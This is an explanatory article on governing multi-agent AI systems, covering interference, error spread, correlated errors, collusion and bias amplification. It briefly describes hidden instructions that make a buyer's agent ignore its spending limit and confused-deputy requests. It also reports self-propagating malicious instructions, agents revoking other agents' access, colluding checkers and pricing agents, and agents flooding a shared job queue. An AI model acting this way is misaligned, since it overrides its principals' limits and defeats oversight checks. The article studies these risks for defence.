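# Governance of multi-agent AI systems: how agents interfere with one another, and who stays in control

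## What does it mean for one AI agent to interfere with another?

Governance of multi-agent AI systems means the rules, technical controls and institutions that people use to direct groups of AI agents and answer for what those groups do. An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps and can act on a computer system, or through it on the world, without a person choosing each step. Companies use agents to write software, do research and process documents. When several agents work in the same place, each becomes part of the environment the others work in, and the group can fail even if every agent would have done its job properly alone.

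### Agents and the links between them

The agents discussed here are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts. The model does the planning. The harness turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back as new text, and it may stop at certain points to ask a person for approval. The scaffold supplies tools, such as a memory or access to a database. Together, these parts run a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. A coding program that edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that translates a paragraph in one pass is not,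 because it has no such loop.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a controlled comparison of agent groups by researchers at Google and MIT, write the loop down more exactly. Let *h* be the agent's history, meaning the task it received plus everything it has done and observed so far. One turn of the loop is then

*a* = π(*h*),  *o* = E(*a*),  *h*′ = *h* ⊕ (*a*, *o*).

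The model picks an action from those its tools allow, and the environment returns an observation. The software adds both to the history, and the next turn starts from there. So what an agent does next depends on its model, its history, the actions available to it and the environment. Another agent can often affect the last three.

Every agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. When one agent hands work to another, the second agent's principal is still the person or organisation on whose authority both act, not the agent that handed over the work.

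Two agents form a multi-agent system when at least one of them can affect what the other does or knows. Reid and colleagues call any channel through which this happens a link. A message is a link, and so is a folder that both agents can write to. Ten copies of one agent, each with its own history, count as ten agents. Because the definition is so wide, an organisation can have a multi-agent system without having set out to build one. For example, two employees' assistants, each serving only its own user, become linked as soon as both can edit the same calendar.

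Words such as "plan", "negotiate" and "collude" are used here to describe patterns in what agents do, without implying that the agents understand or intend anything.

### Four arrangements

People run agents in groups mostly for speed and breadth. In Claude Research, a product of the AI company Anthropic, a lead agent sends out others to search. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) reports that this group beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, while using 3.75 times as many tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes). How the agents in a group are connected determines who can influence whom, and four arrangements are common.

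The simplest arrangement is to give several agents the same question and pool their answers, without letting any agent see another's work. Each agent is linked only to whatever pools the answers. Grok 4 Heavy, a 2025 product from xAI, ran several agents in parallel on one task. Pooling can mean a vote, but in the version that Kim and colleagues tested, the software joined the answers together without comparing them.

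In a chain, each agent's output becomes the next one's input. Suppose a bank handles loan applications with three agents. One reads the payslips and extracts an income figure, the next compares that figure with the lending rules, and the last drafts the decision. Each agent can influence only those after it, and the last agent never sees the payslips unless the system passes them along. In customer-facing systems, according to Reid and colleagues, an agent that routes a query to a specialist agent typically hands over the whole original context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. The loan decision is also a consequential decision, meaning one that seriously affects a person, such as a decision about credit, work, housing, health care or liberty.

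An orchestrator is an agent that splits up a task, gives the pieces to subordinate agents and assembles the results. Depending on the design, it may also overrule a subordinate or decide when the work is finished. This makes it a convenient place to put a check, but also a bottleneck. The split is not always sensible. Kim and colleagues describe a group of agents told to craft a stone wall in the game Minecraft. One subordinate looked up the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting, although the lookup took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. A single agent did the whole job in three steps.

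Peers talk to one another directly, with no agent in charge. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can start a team whose members exchange messages and work from a shared task list. Anthropic's documentation contrasts these teams with subagents, which return a result to the agent that started them. Among *n* peers, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs can exchange messages, which makes six pairs for four agents and 45 for ten. An orchestrator with ten subordinates has ten links to manage.

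Real systems mix these arrangements. Kim and colleagues use "hybrid" for a design with an orchestrator and some links between its subordinates, and they found it had the highest coordination overhead of the designs they tried. Relative to one agent working alone, the overhead was 58% for independent agents, 263% for peers, 285% under an orchestrator and 515% for the hybrid. Appointing a leader doesn't always change much. When Anthropic had swarms of agents build computer games, it told some swarms to take assignments from one agent as their "CEO" and let others form their own teams. The games were bad either way.

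Reid and colleagues, who consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026, found that organisations rarely connected agents on purpose, except in coding, where one agent starts others to work on subtasks in parallel. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), which reports a survey for the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from companies with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 22% from smaller companies. Those figures cover all agents, whether or not they work in groups.

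### Influence and interference

One AI agent interferes with another when it influences the other's behaviour in a way that the affected agent's principal has not authorised. Influence is any effect of one agent on another's behaviour. Most of it is wanted, since there would be little reason to have a group of agents if they had no effect on one another. For example, an orchestrator influences other agents by assigning them tasks, and a reviewing agent influences a coding agent when its objection leads the coding agent to revise its work.

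Whether one agent has interfered with another depends on whether its action was authorised, regardless of harm or intent. An agent that tidies up another's half-finished file without being given that job has interfered, even if it improves the file. If the first agent in the bank's chain passes on a wrong income figure, it does damage, but through a channel the bank set up for income figures, so this is a spreading error rather than interference. Authorisation is a more useful test than harm for anyone designing controls, because a system can check a permission before an action takes place but can measure damage only afterwards.

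Whether an influence counts as interference also depends on whose authorisation matters. When a seller's agent offers a discount to a buyer's agent, the offer changes what the buyer's agent does in the way the buyer hoped when sending it to negotiate. If the offer also contains a hidden instruction to ignore the buyer's spending limit, the seller may have approved that instruction, but the buyer, whose agent it affects, has not.

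It can be unclear whether an act meets this definition, because principals approve channels and roles in advance and seldom rule on individual messages. Reid and colleagues describe a case that security engineers call the confused deputy, in which an agent that lacks a permission persuades an agent that has it to act on its behalf. The second agent treats the request as legitimate, and the message travels along a permitted channel. It still seems right to call this interference, since a principal who lets agents send each other requests has not agreed that every request should be granted. Where the principal's instructions are vague, though, reasonable people could disagree about what they cover. Whether anyone has the authority to settle such a disagreement depends on whether the agents belong to one organisation, to several under common rules, or to parties with no common authority.

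Interference can reach an agent by three routes, and the loop described above makes it fairly easy to see where each one enters.

The most obvious way for one agent to interfere with another is to send it a message. The software adds the message to the receiving agent's history, and the model chooses its next action based on that history. The message may be false, or it may be an instruction that looks like information. Some malicious instructions also cause the receiving agent to pass them on to the next agent.

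Agents also respond to what they see other agents do, even without receiving a message. If one agent skips a test or takes more than its share of a common resource, and another sees it, the observation enters the second agent's history much as a message would. The first agent may not intend to influence the second. This kind of influence is hard to govern because a principal who lets an agent read a shared record has rarely considered which of the recorded actions the agent may copy.

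The remaining route is to change another agent's files, permissions or running processes. In the notation above, the environment E starts to respond differently, or an action drops out of the set that the agent can choose from. This can happen in everyday coding. Epoch AI points out that each copy of Claude Code can change the repository, the shared store of code, in which other copies are working. Members of a Claude Code team do not get separate working copies of the files, so Anthropic tells users to divide the work so that each member owns different files. Even without hostility, two agents with the same goal and the same principal can overwrite each other's work. In more serious cases, an agent could revoke another's access or shut down its process. A log of messages between agents would capture the first route but could miss the other two.

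### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Authorisation is a matter of how one agent affects another. Why a group fails is a separate question, and the answer often lies in what its members are trying to achieve. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate in the first place. (They deal separately with failures that come from plain incompetence or from security weaknesses, where goals matter less.)

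Miscoordination occurs when agents that share a goal fail to act in ways that fit together. Two agents competing for a single prize do not share a goal in this sense, because each wants the prize for itself. Hammond and colleagues illustrate miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, that they trained further on driving rules. One copy learned the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training. Because the experimenters chose incompatible conventions, the result does not estimate how often agents would clash on real roads, but it does show that two agents can each follow a sound rule and still block an emergency vehicle. Hammond and colleagues expect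 such failures to become rarer as models get better at communicating, except where agents have no time or no channel to do so.

They are less hopeful about conflict, which arises between agents whose goals differ but overlap. They define it broadly, as any outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one agent could have done better without any other doing worse. This includes war and lawsuits, but also smaller disputes. For example, an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. If every assistant does this, nobody can get a table, even though each has served its own user faithfully. Making agents more obedient to their principals does not remove conflict when the principals want different things, and more capable agents may pursue those conflicting goals harder.

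Collusion is cooperation that people do not want because it harms others or breaks the rules the agents work under. Markets are the standard example. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues cite findings that adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed. Those algorithms were much simpler than language models. This can happen without anyone intending it, since an algorithm can learn by trial and error that high prices are profitable as long as the rival's prices stay high too. The same concern applies when one agent checks another's work, because the check is worth little if the two cooperate.

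These failures do not always involve interference. The two drivers miscoordinated although neither did anything to the other that its principal had ruled out. Collusion between sellers' agents is more troublesome. Each agent influences the other, and both principals may be pleased with the outcome, but customers, who are not the principal of either agent, pay higher prices. Even a perfect ban on interference would not prevent this.

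## How do errors grow when agents work toward a shared goal?

Agents that share a goal have no reason to mislead one another, but their errors can still grow in two ways. One agent can build on another's mistake. This leads to error amplification, in which errors become more frequent or more severe because agents use one another's output. Several agents can also make the same mistake separately, usually because they run on the same model or read the same material. These correlated errors make checking one agent's work with another less reliable than it seems.

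### Errors that pass down a chain

Suppose the first agent in the bank's chain of three misreads a payslip. The second correctly compares the wrong income with the lending rules, and the third correctly drafts a refusal based on that comparison.

A simple model shows how quickly such errors add up. Let *q*(*t*) be the probability that the work contains an error after agent *t* has handled it. An agent that receives flawed work corrects it with probability *r*, and an agent that receives sound work spoils it with probability *e*. Then

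*q*(*t*) = *q*(*t* − 1)(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*(*t* − 1))*e*.

The first term covers inherited errors that survive, and the second covers new ones. Suppose the task starts out free of errors, so that *q*(0) = 0, and each agent has a 5% chance of introducing one. The chance of a wrong result then depends heavily on *r*:

| Agents in the chain | Wrong if *r* = 0.5 | Wrong if *r* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
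| 2 | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 8.9% | 20.5% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 32.6% |
| 20 | 9.1% | 43.9% |

The recurrence has the solution *q*(*t*) = *e*/(*e* + *r*) × [1 − (1 − *e* − *r*)^*t*], so the error rate rises towards a ceiling of *e*/(*e* + *r*). With *r* = 0.5, the ceiling is about 9%, and five agents come close to it. With *r* = 0.05, the ceiling is 50%, and the error rate keeps rising as many more agents are added.

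The model makes the strong assumptions that every agent has the same *e* and *r*, that an error is either present or absent, and that an old error is as easy to correct as a new one. Old errors are probably harder to correct, because later work comes to depend on them. A single agent that worked through all five steps would also build on its own mistakes, so splitting the work does harm only if the separate agents introduce more errors or catch fewer. A new agent might catch more because it comes to the work fresh, or fewer because it often receives a summary instead of the original material.

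Under the same formula, each further agent lowers the error rate if the first draft is bad enough to start above the ceiling. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, observed something similar in chains where every agent received the original question and all earlier answers. They ran 500 chains on ten subjects with three different models, split each answer into single claims and scored how far those claims lacked support. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Factual accuracy, however, also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, perhaps because the later agents dropped or softened doubtful claims and lost some correct detail. The improvement may not carry over to the bank's agents, because they each do a different job instead of revising one answer, and have little to check an inherited figure against.

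### How far one false claim travels

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that *r* was close to zero in groups of agents that reuse one another's text. After a few rounds, an agent may see the same claim in the output of three others and treat this as confirmation, although all three took it from the same source. Xie and colleagues call the end state false consensus, in which the share of agents relying on a false claim stays above a set threshold for several rounds.

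Their model extends the recurrence from a chain to any arrangement. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* relies on the false claim in round *t*. Then

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*))*f*ᵢ(*t*),  *f*ᵢ(*t*) = 1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*)).

The recovery rate δ corresponds to *r*, and *f* replaces the constant *e*. Here *f* is the chance that agent *i* picks up the claim from at least one of the agents *j* whose output it reads, and β is the chance of picking it up from any single agent that relies on the claim. For groups of peers, the researchers fitted β = 0.37. An agent that reads three peers relying on the claim then has a 1 − 0.63³ ≈ 75% chance of adopting it in one round.

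When few agents hold a claim, it tends to spread if, roughly, affected agents win over others faster than they recover. Xie and colleagues write this condition as βλ > δ, where β is the rate of spread between agents, δ is the rate of recovery, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whom. (If every agent reads *k* others, λ = *k*.) They offer the test only as a heuristic. It fails for a chain without feedback, where λ is zero but an error can still travel from end to end.

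The researchers tested six frameworks, which are software kits for building groups of agents. Two arranged the agents in chains, two used an orchestrator, and two had the agents work as peers. The researchers gave the first agent standing instructions that included a plausible but outdated notice saying a data source had moved. In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some groups that included a reviewer. The fitted values of δ were between 0 and 0.025 per round.

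Those runs probably overstate how far an ordinary error would spread, since an agent has good reason to trust its own instructions. When the researchers put a false claim in an ordinary message and stated it plainly, it seldom reached the final product. The main exception was one framework's logic and calculation tasks, where it did so in 46.7% of runs. But when the researchers presented a false claim as company policy, it reached the final product in 85% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks.

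How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In the two frameworks with an orchestrator, an error that started with the orchestrator infected the whole group. When it started with a subordinate, the infection rate was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. An orchestrator can therefore filter out its subordinates' mistakes while spreading its own.

Xie and colleagues also argue that a group becomes harder to correct over time. This is plausible, but their evidence is thin. They counted the rounds of contaminated work before a correction and found 1.0 when the correction came at step two and 3.9 when it came at step six. That count would rise with delay whether or not the group resisted correction.

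As a remedy, they built a program that sits between the agents and splits each message into single claims. It compares these with a record of confirmed claims, blocks any message that contradicts the record and sends it back for rewriting. On stricter settings, it also looks for evidence about claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. In tests on three frameworks, the final product stayed free of the planted error in 89% of runs on the fastest setting and 94% on the strictest, which used 2.7 times as many tokens per successful run. When each agent only reviewed its own output before sending it, the final product stayed free of the error in 32% of runs. In a separate comparison, detecting errors without blocking messages barely helped, with the final product staying clean in 3.1% of runs, against 2.2% with no defence.

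### Errors in different arrangements

Kim and colleagues studied the same problem by comparing different ways of arranging agents. They estimated the coordination overhead of each arrangement and, from the tokens recorded in each run, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They also counted completed tasks across six tests, which ranged from web research to programming.

| Arrangement | Error amplification in the run record | Tasks completed |
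|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Peers | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Orchestrator | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% |

Independent agents failed 63% of the tasks and a single agent failed 53%, a ratio of about 1.2, so the amplification figure of 17.2 does not mean a seventeenfold rise in wrong answers. The independent agents worked separately, so none of them could build on another's mistake, and their errors went straight into the pooled answer. When Kim and colleagues tried to predict success from all their measurements together, amplification on its own had no significant effect.

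Single agents overlooked facts they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, and an orchestrator that cross-checked the work reduced this to 8.3%. The hybrid arrangement, which adds more links between agents, did worse than a single agent on accumulated rounding and conversion errors. It also had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% under a plain orchestrator. Adding links is not always safer, because they can spread mistakes as well as corrections.

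### Predicting a group's errors from its members

Testing every possible arrangement in full would be expensive. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, examined whether measurements of individual agents could predict what the whole group does with an error. Their method, called REPA, begins with two runs of the same question that differ only in one planted error. A separate model scores how far each agent's input and output differ between the runs, with a score for each of four kinds of error, such as false facts and irrelevance to the task. From many such pairs, REPA fits two matrices for each agent:

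*x*ᵢₙ = *A f*,  *x*ₒᵤₜ = *M x*ᵢₙ.

The vector *f* lists the differences in everything that reaches the agent. The matrix *A* describes how these differences combine into a difference in the agent's input, and *M* describes how much of that difference passes into its output. An agent that usually corrects errors has small entries in *M*. Multiplying the matrices along the route that messages take gives a prediction for the final answer, without anyone having to check the agents' intermediate work.

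The researchers used three Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba and six workflows, including a chain, a vote, a debate and an orchestrator. The main tests used questions whose answers require facts from more than one document. REPA's ranking of which conditions would suffer most from an error had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, where 1 would be perfect. A direct fit from the planted error to the final answer, which ignored the agents in between, reached 0.47. REPA's advantage was much smaller in predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for the direct fit. REPA seems better suited to choosing between designs than to forecasting how badly a given design will fail.

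Yu and colleagues then used REPA to decide where to step in. They disabled the roles of selected agents, which lowered accuracy to about 0.17, and allowed each repair method to restore the original instructions of at most one agent. REPA selected the agent whose work had deteriorated more than its worsened inputs could explain. Restoring that agent raised accuracy to about 0.31, nearly the 0.32 of the intact groups. In another test, the researchers gave retrieved documents only to the agent that REPA selected. This used 16% more tokens than no retrieval and raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points. Giving the documents to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens as giving them to one, and was clearly more accurate for only one of the three models. These results are encouraging for targeted correction, although even the intact groups had low accuracy and the researchers had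 introduced the faults themselves.

The same experiments also found that a false fact in one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points, averaged over the six workflows, while a false fact in the input that all agents shared lowered it by 16 to 27 points. The smaller drop is not directly comparable to the near-total spread that Xie and colleagues saw, because they counted agents that adopted a claim, whereas Yu and colleagues counted wrong final answers. The larger drop is easier to explain, since an agent that has read the same wrong document as the others has little basis for catching their mistake.

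### Mistakes that agents share

Agents can also err together without exchanging a word. Suppose *n* agents each estimate a quantity, every estimate has variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The average of the estimates then has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. If the errors were independent, the variance would be σ²/*n*. The effective number of independent voices is the number of independent agents that would give the same variance as the correlated ones:

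*n*ₑ = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Five agents with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent agents. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. It is exact for averages but only a guide for votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. It used 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted for only 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine were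 wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The test treats the answer most people chose as correct, and people disagreed on some items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of the sentences, though the models' votes would still not be independent.

Estimates of ρ vary with the task and with how researchers measure it. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports ρ ≈ 0.52 for five models that sorted software packages, which makes them worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. This estimate counts agreement on correct answers as well as shared errors, so it probably overstates how correlated the errors are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions. Some of this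 correlation would appear among any forecasters, because a surprising event makes them all wrong in the same direction. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports the highest figure, a correlation of 0.96 between three trading signals from language models. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, while the majority of three independent signals with the same individual accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

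Models from different companies can still make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that this happens because the models have overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and similar architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote did worse even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

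Averaging has a further limit when the agents share a bias, meaning that their errors lean in one direction. In that case the mean squared error of the average is

*b*² + σ²/*n*ₑ,

where *b* is the shared bias, and no number of agents removes the first term. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, measured this with teams of up to 30 copies of the same model. The task was to make order-of-magnitude estimates of quantities in subjects such as physics and geography. Bias on individual questions accounted for about 87% of the squared error, and averaging reduced the error by only about 6%. A shared prejudice about a group of people would survive averaging for the same reason.

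A relay probably also lets more errors through when its agents tend to make the same mistakes. An agent's chance *r* of catching an inherited error is likely to be low if it would have made that error itself. A bank that uses one model for all three steps of its loan process should expect the later agents to catch fewer errors than separate reviewers would.

### Identical choices

Copies of one model tend to take similar actions as well as give similar answers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several cases. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose one of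 two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

A coincidence of names does little harm, but the same tendency can exhaust a shared resource. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents soon set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Retrying quickly is sensible for an agent alone on a system but ruinous when every agent does it, so testing one agent at a time would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

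These agents ran on the same model with the same or similar instructions, which is close to the worst case. Anthropic expects agents in everyday use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be copies of Claude, but still much less than people in the same situation. It suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules for sharing, and says the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

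### When working together helps

Anthropic's search for software flaws had a much better outcome. Forty-five agents looked for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each had its own virtual machine, but they shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic also ran agents that worked alone, each on a section of code chosen in advance. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

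That works out at roughly 100,000 tokens per flaw for the group and 310,000 for the independent agents, but the comparison isn't fair. Anthropic had told the independent agents to look only in each project's core code, and about half of the group's flaws lay elsewhere. Where both searched the same code, they used a similar number of tokens per flaw. The clearest gain seems to have come from letting the agents decide where to look. The group's members also built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. The group still missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so there is a case for using both methods.

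Errors had little opportunity to spread in this search because no agent relied directly on another's work. Kim and colleagues also found that results depended on the structure of the task. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation and news while a second read company filings and a third looked at operations. A group under an orchestrator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on such tasks. On planning tasks in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of group scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

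A group also needs a way to recognise a right answer when one of its members finds it. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this on school mathematics problems, using 13 fairly small models that mostly had to answer before explaining. A single agent was right on 34.3% of the problems. With 30 copies, at least one was right on 54.4%, but voting achieved almost none of this improvement because the most common answer stayed the same however many copies voted. A reliable check, such as a program that tests each answer, could have let the group keep the rare correct ones. In Anthropic's search, the agent that judged the reported flaws did this checking. There is often no quick way to check whether a loan decision was right, so extra agents are less useful there.

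Variety among the agents helps on some tasks. In the order-of-magnitude estimates, a team of five different models did better than any of its members, presumably because their biases partly cancelled out. On the questions with a single right answer, mixed teams did not beat their strongest member. The skill of a single agent also matters. Kim and colleagues found that groups tended to do worse than one agent on tasks that the agent already completed more than about 45% of the time, because there was less room to improve and coordination still added overhead. They used models from 2025, so today's models would exceed 45% on many more tasks.

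How well a task divides among agents can change partway through a project. In February 2026, Anthropic reported on a team of agents working on a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. While many separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Later the agents turned to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which is in effect one giant task. Every agent then hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

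## How can a group be biased when its members are not?

In the estimation tasks above, bias meant errors that lean in one direction. Two other kinds of bias matter once agents influence one another. A group can treat people unequally, for example by refusing women loans that it would grant to men with the same finances. It can also drift towards one of several equally good options, such as one of two names for the same thing. This drift may be harmless, but it is easy to measure, and the same process could lead a group to a harmful choice. A group can be more or less biased, in either sense, than tests of its members suggest.

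### Unequal treatment

Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, tested whether agents favour some people more strongly after reading one another's reasoning. They adapted 70 scenarios from an existing Anthropic test for discrimination, such as allocating a kidney or granting a visa, and gave each one three candidates who differed mainly in age, gender and race. Every agent had to divide a probability of 1 among the candidates and explain its choice. The researchers scored the split with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. For three candidates, their calculation comes to

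*G* = ⅔ × (highest probability − lowest probability).

An even split scores 0, a split of 60%, 20% and 20% scores 0.27, and a split of 70%, 20% and 10% scores 0.40.

The simplest arrangement was a chain of four identical agents, each of which read the reasoning of all those before it. Between the first agent and the last, *G* rose for seven of the eight models, by 22% to 65%. With GPT-4o it rose from 0.077 to 0.109, so the average gap between the most and least favoured candidates grew from about 12 to 16 percentage points. The gap grew from 40 to 58 points with DeepSeek-R1 and shrank from 22 to 18 with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

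More elaborate arrangements did not help much. Li and colleagues gave the agents professions, such as doctor and lawyer, or jobs, such as analyst and summariser. An agent assigned to criticise earlier answers lowered *G* for six of the eight models, but the summariser that followed raised it again every time. *G* rose most steeply when the researchers linked several densely connected groups end to end, going from 0.067 to 0.160 with GPT-4o.

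Li and colleagues attribute this to later agents deferring to earlier ones. The first agent leans slightly towards one candidate, perhaps by chance, and writes down a reason. The next agent treats the reason as evidence and leans further. In one DeepSeek-R1 chain, the four agents gave the same person 50%, 60%, 70% and 70%, and the last three justified their figures in nearly the same words. *G* also rose less when each agent saw only the previous agent's answer. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) measured stereotyping on three other tests and likewise found that denser communication generally made it worse.

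It is less clear that a rising *G* means growing prejudice. The agents had instructions to take age, race and gender into account. In the kidney scenario, the candidates were 50, 80 and 90, and there is a medical case for preferring the youngest. In the DeepSeek-R1 example, the agents were choosing whose account to suspend, so being "prioritised" may not have been an advantage. *G* measures how decided the agents are, so it would also rise if they were settling on an answer for a good reason. A chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents did end up favouring younger people, women and Black people overall, which is some evidence of a real lean. But the first agents' splits were already uneven, so this experiment mostly shows groups amplifying a lean that their members already had.

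Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, planted the bias themselves. Their agents predicted from school records whether students would pass a course, and some agents had a hidden instruction to favour one gender in borderline cases. The researchers compared three pipelines:

- One agent made the prediction alone.
- Another agent first summarised patterns in the data for the predicting agent.
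- A conventional statistical model also made a prediction. If it agreed with the predicting agent, the system used the statistical model's figure. If not, a third agent acted as judge.

They measured how far the hidden instruction moved the predictions:

*F* = (*b*₁ − *r*₁) + (*r*₂ − *b*₂).

Here *b* and *r* are the predicted failure rates without and with the instruction, 1 marks the favoured gender and 2 the other. In the mathematics course, *F* averaged 0.205 across five models in the two-agent pipeline when only the predicting agent was instructed to favour women. Adding the statistical model and the judge cut this average to 0.054, a fall of 74%. The protection was weaker when every agent had the hidden instruction, because the judge then settled disagreements to the favoured gender's advantage. With Gemini 3, *F* rose from 0.077 with one biased agent to 0.366 with three.

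Wu and colleagues conclude that interaction amplifies bias beyond the sum of the agents' separate effects, but in their largest pipeline this held for only two of the five models. With Gemini 3, the separate effects added up to 0.188, about half the joint effect. With GPT-5.4, they added up to 0.070, compared with a joint effect of 0.103. With the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen models, the joint effect was smaller than the sum. A safer reading is that several biased agents together do more damage than any one of them.

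Differences between the two experiments explain much of the contrast. Li and colleagues planted nothing and set questions without a right answer, so each agent had little to rely on except the previous agents' opinions. Wu and colleagues' statistical model used the students' records and not what the agents wrote, so the agents could not influence its output. Interaction seems most likely to amplify bias when every member of the group is guided by the others.

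Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, studied tasks more like the bank's loan decisions. Groups of three different models discussed real records until they agreed on whether a customer would default or whether a person earned more than $50,000. One measure of bias was the gap between accuracy for men and accuracy for women. In one group, the members had gaps of 10.8 to 11.5 percentage points when working alone, but the group's gap was at least 13.3 points. Another group had a smaller gap than any of its members. Across all the groups, the gap typically shrank slightly, by 3% for income and 8% for credit, but a few groups became far more biased, on some measures by up to ten times.

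Those extremes should be interpreted carefully, because even a change from a very small bias to a modest one is a large multiple. The income test also used only 488 people, so chance could move the gap by a point or two. Despite these limits, a bank could not safely infer from these results that three models with acceptable records would make an acceptable group.

### How a convention forms

The naming game shows how a group can come to prefer one option even when it is no better than the others. In *The Dynamics of Social Conventions in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play it. In each round, the software pairs two agents at random, and each picks a word from a fixed list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then learns what its partner chose and remembers its last five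 encounters. It gets no reward for agreement across the group.

Suppose agents choose between two words, A and B, and 55% of current choices are A. Choosing A then earns an average of 0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 50 = 32.5 points, while choosing B earns 17.5. An agent can't see these averages, but it can see what its last five partners chose, and there is a 59% chance that most of them chose A. If every agent copies the majority of its last five partners, A's share of choices rises from 55% to 59%. Once the new choices have filled the agents' memories, repeating this step raises the share to 67%, then to 80%, 94% and over 99%. Real models don't follow such an exact rule, but the feedback is similar because each choice enters another agent's history and makes that agent more likely to choose the same word.

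This explains how a slight preference grows into a convention, but not why groups kept settling on particular words when single agents seemed to have no preference. Ashery and colleagues found this pattern and called it collective bias. If the agents treated the words alike, each word should become the convention equally often.

The likely explanation is that researchers test an agent's preference by its first choice, when its memory is empty (π(*h*) for an empty history *h*, in the earlier notation). A model could be neutral at that point and still respond unevenly later, for instance by switching to A after one failed match but to B only after two. Testing one agent on its own would never produce those histories, so this bias in the members would show only when they interact.

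### The effect of group size

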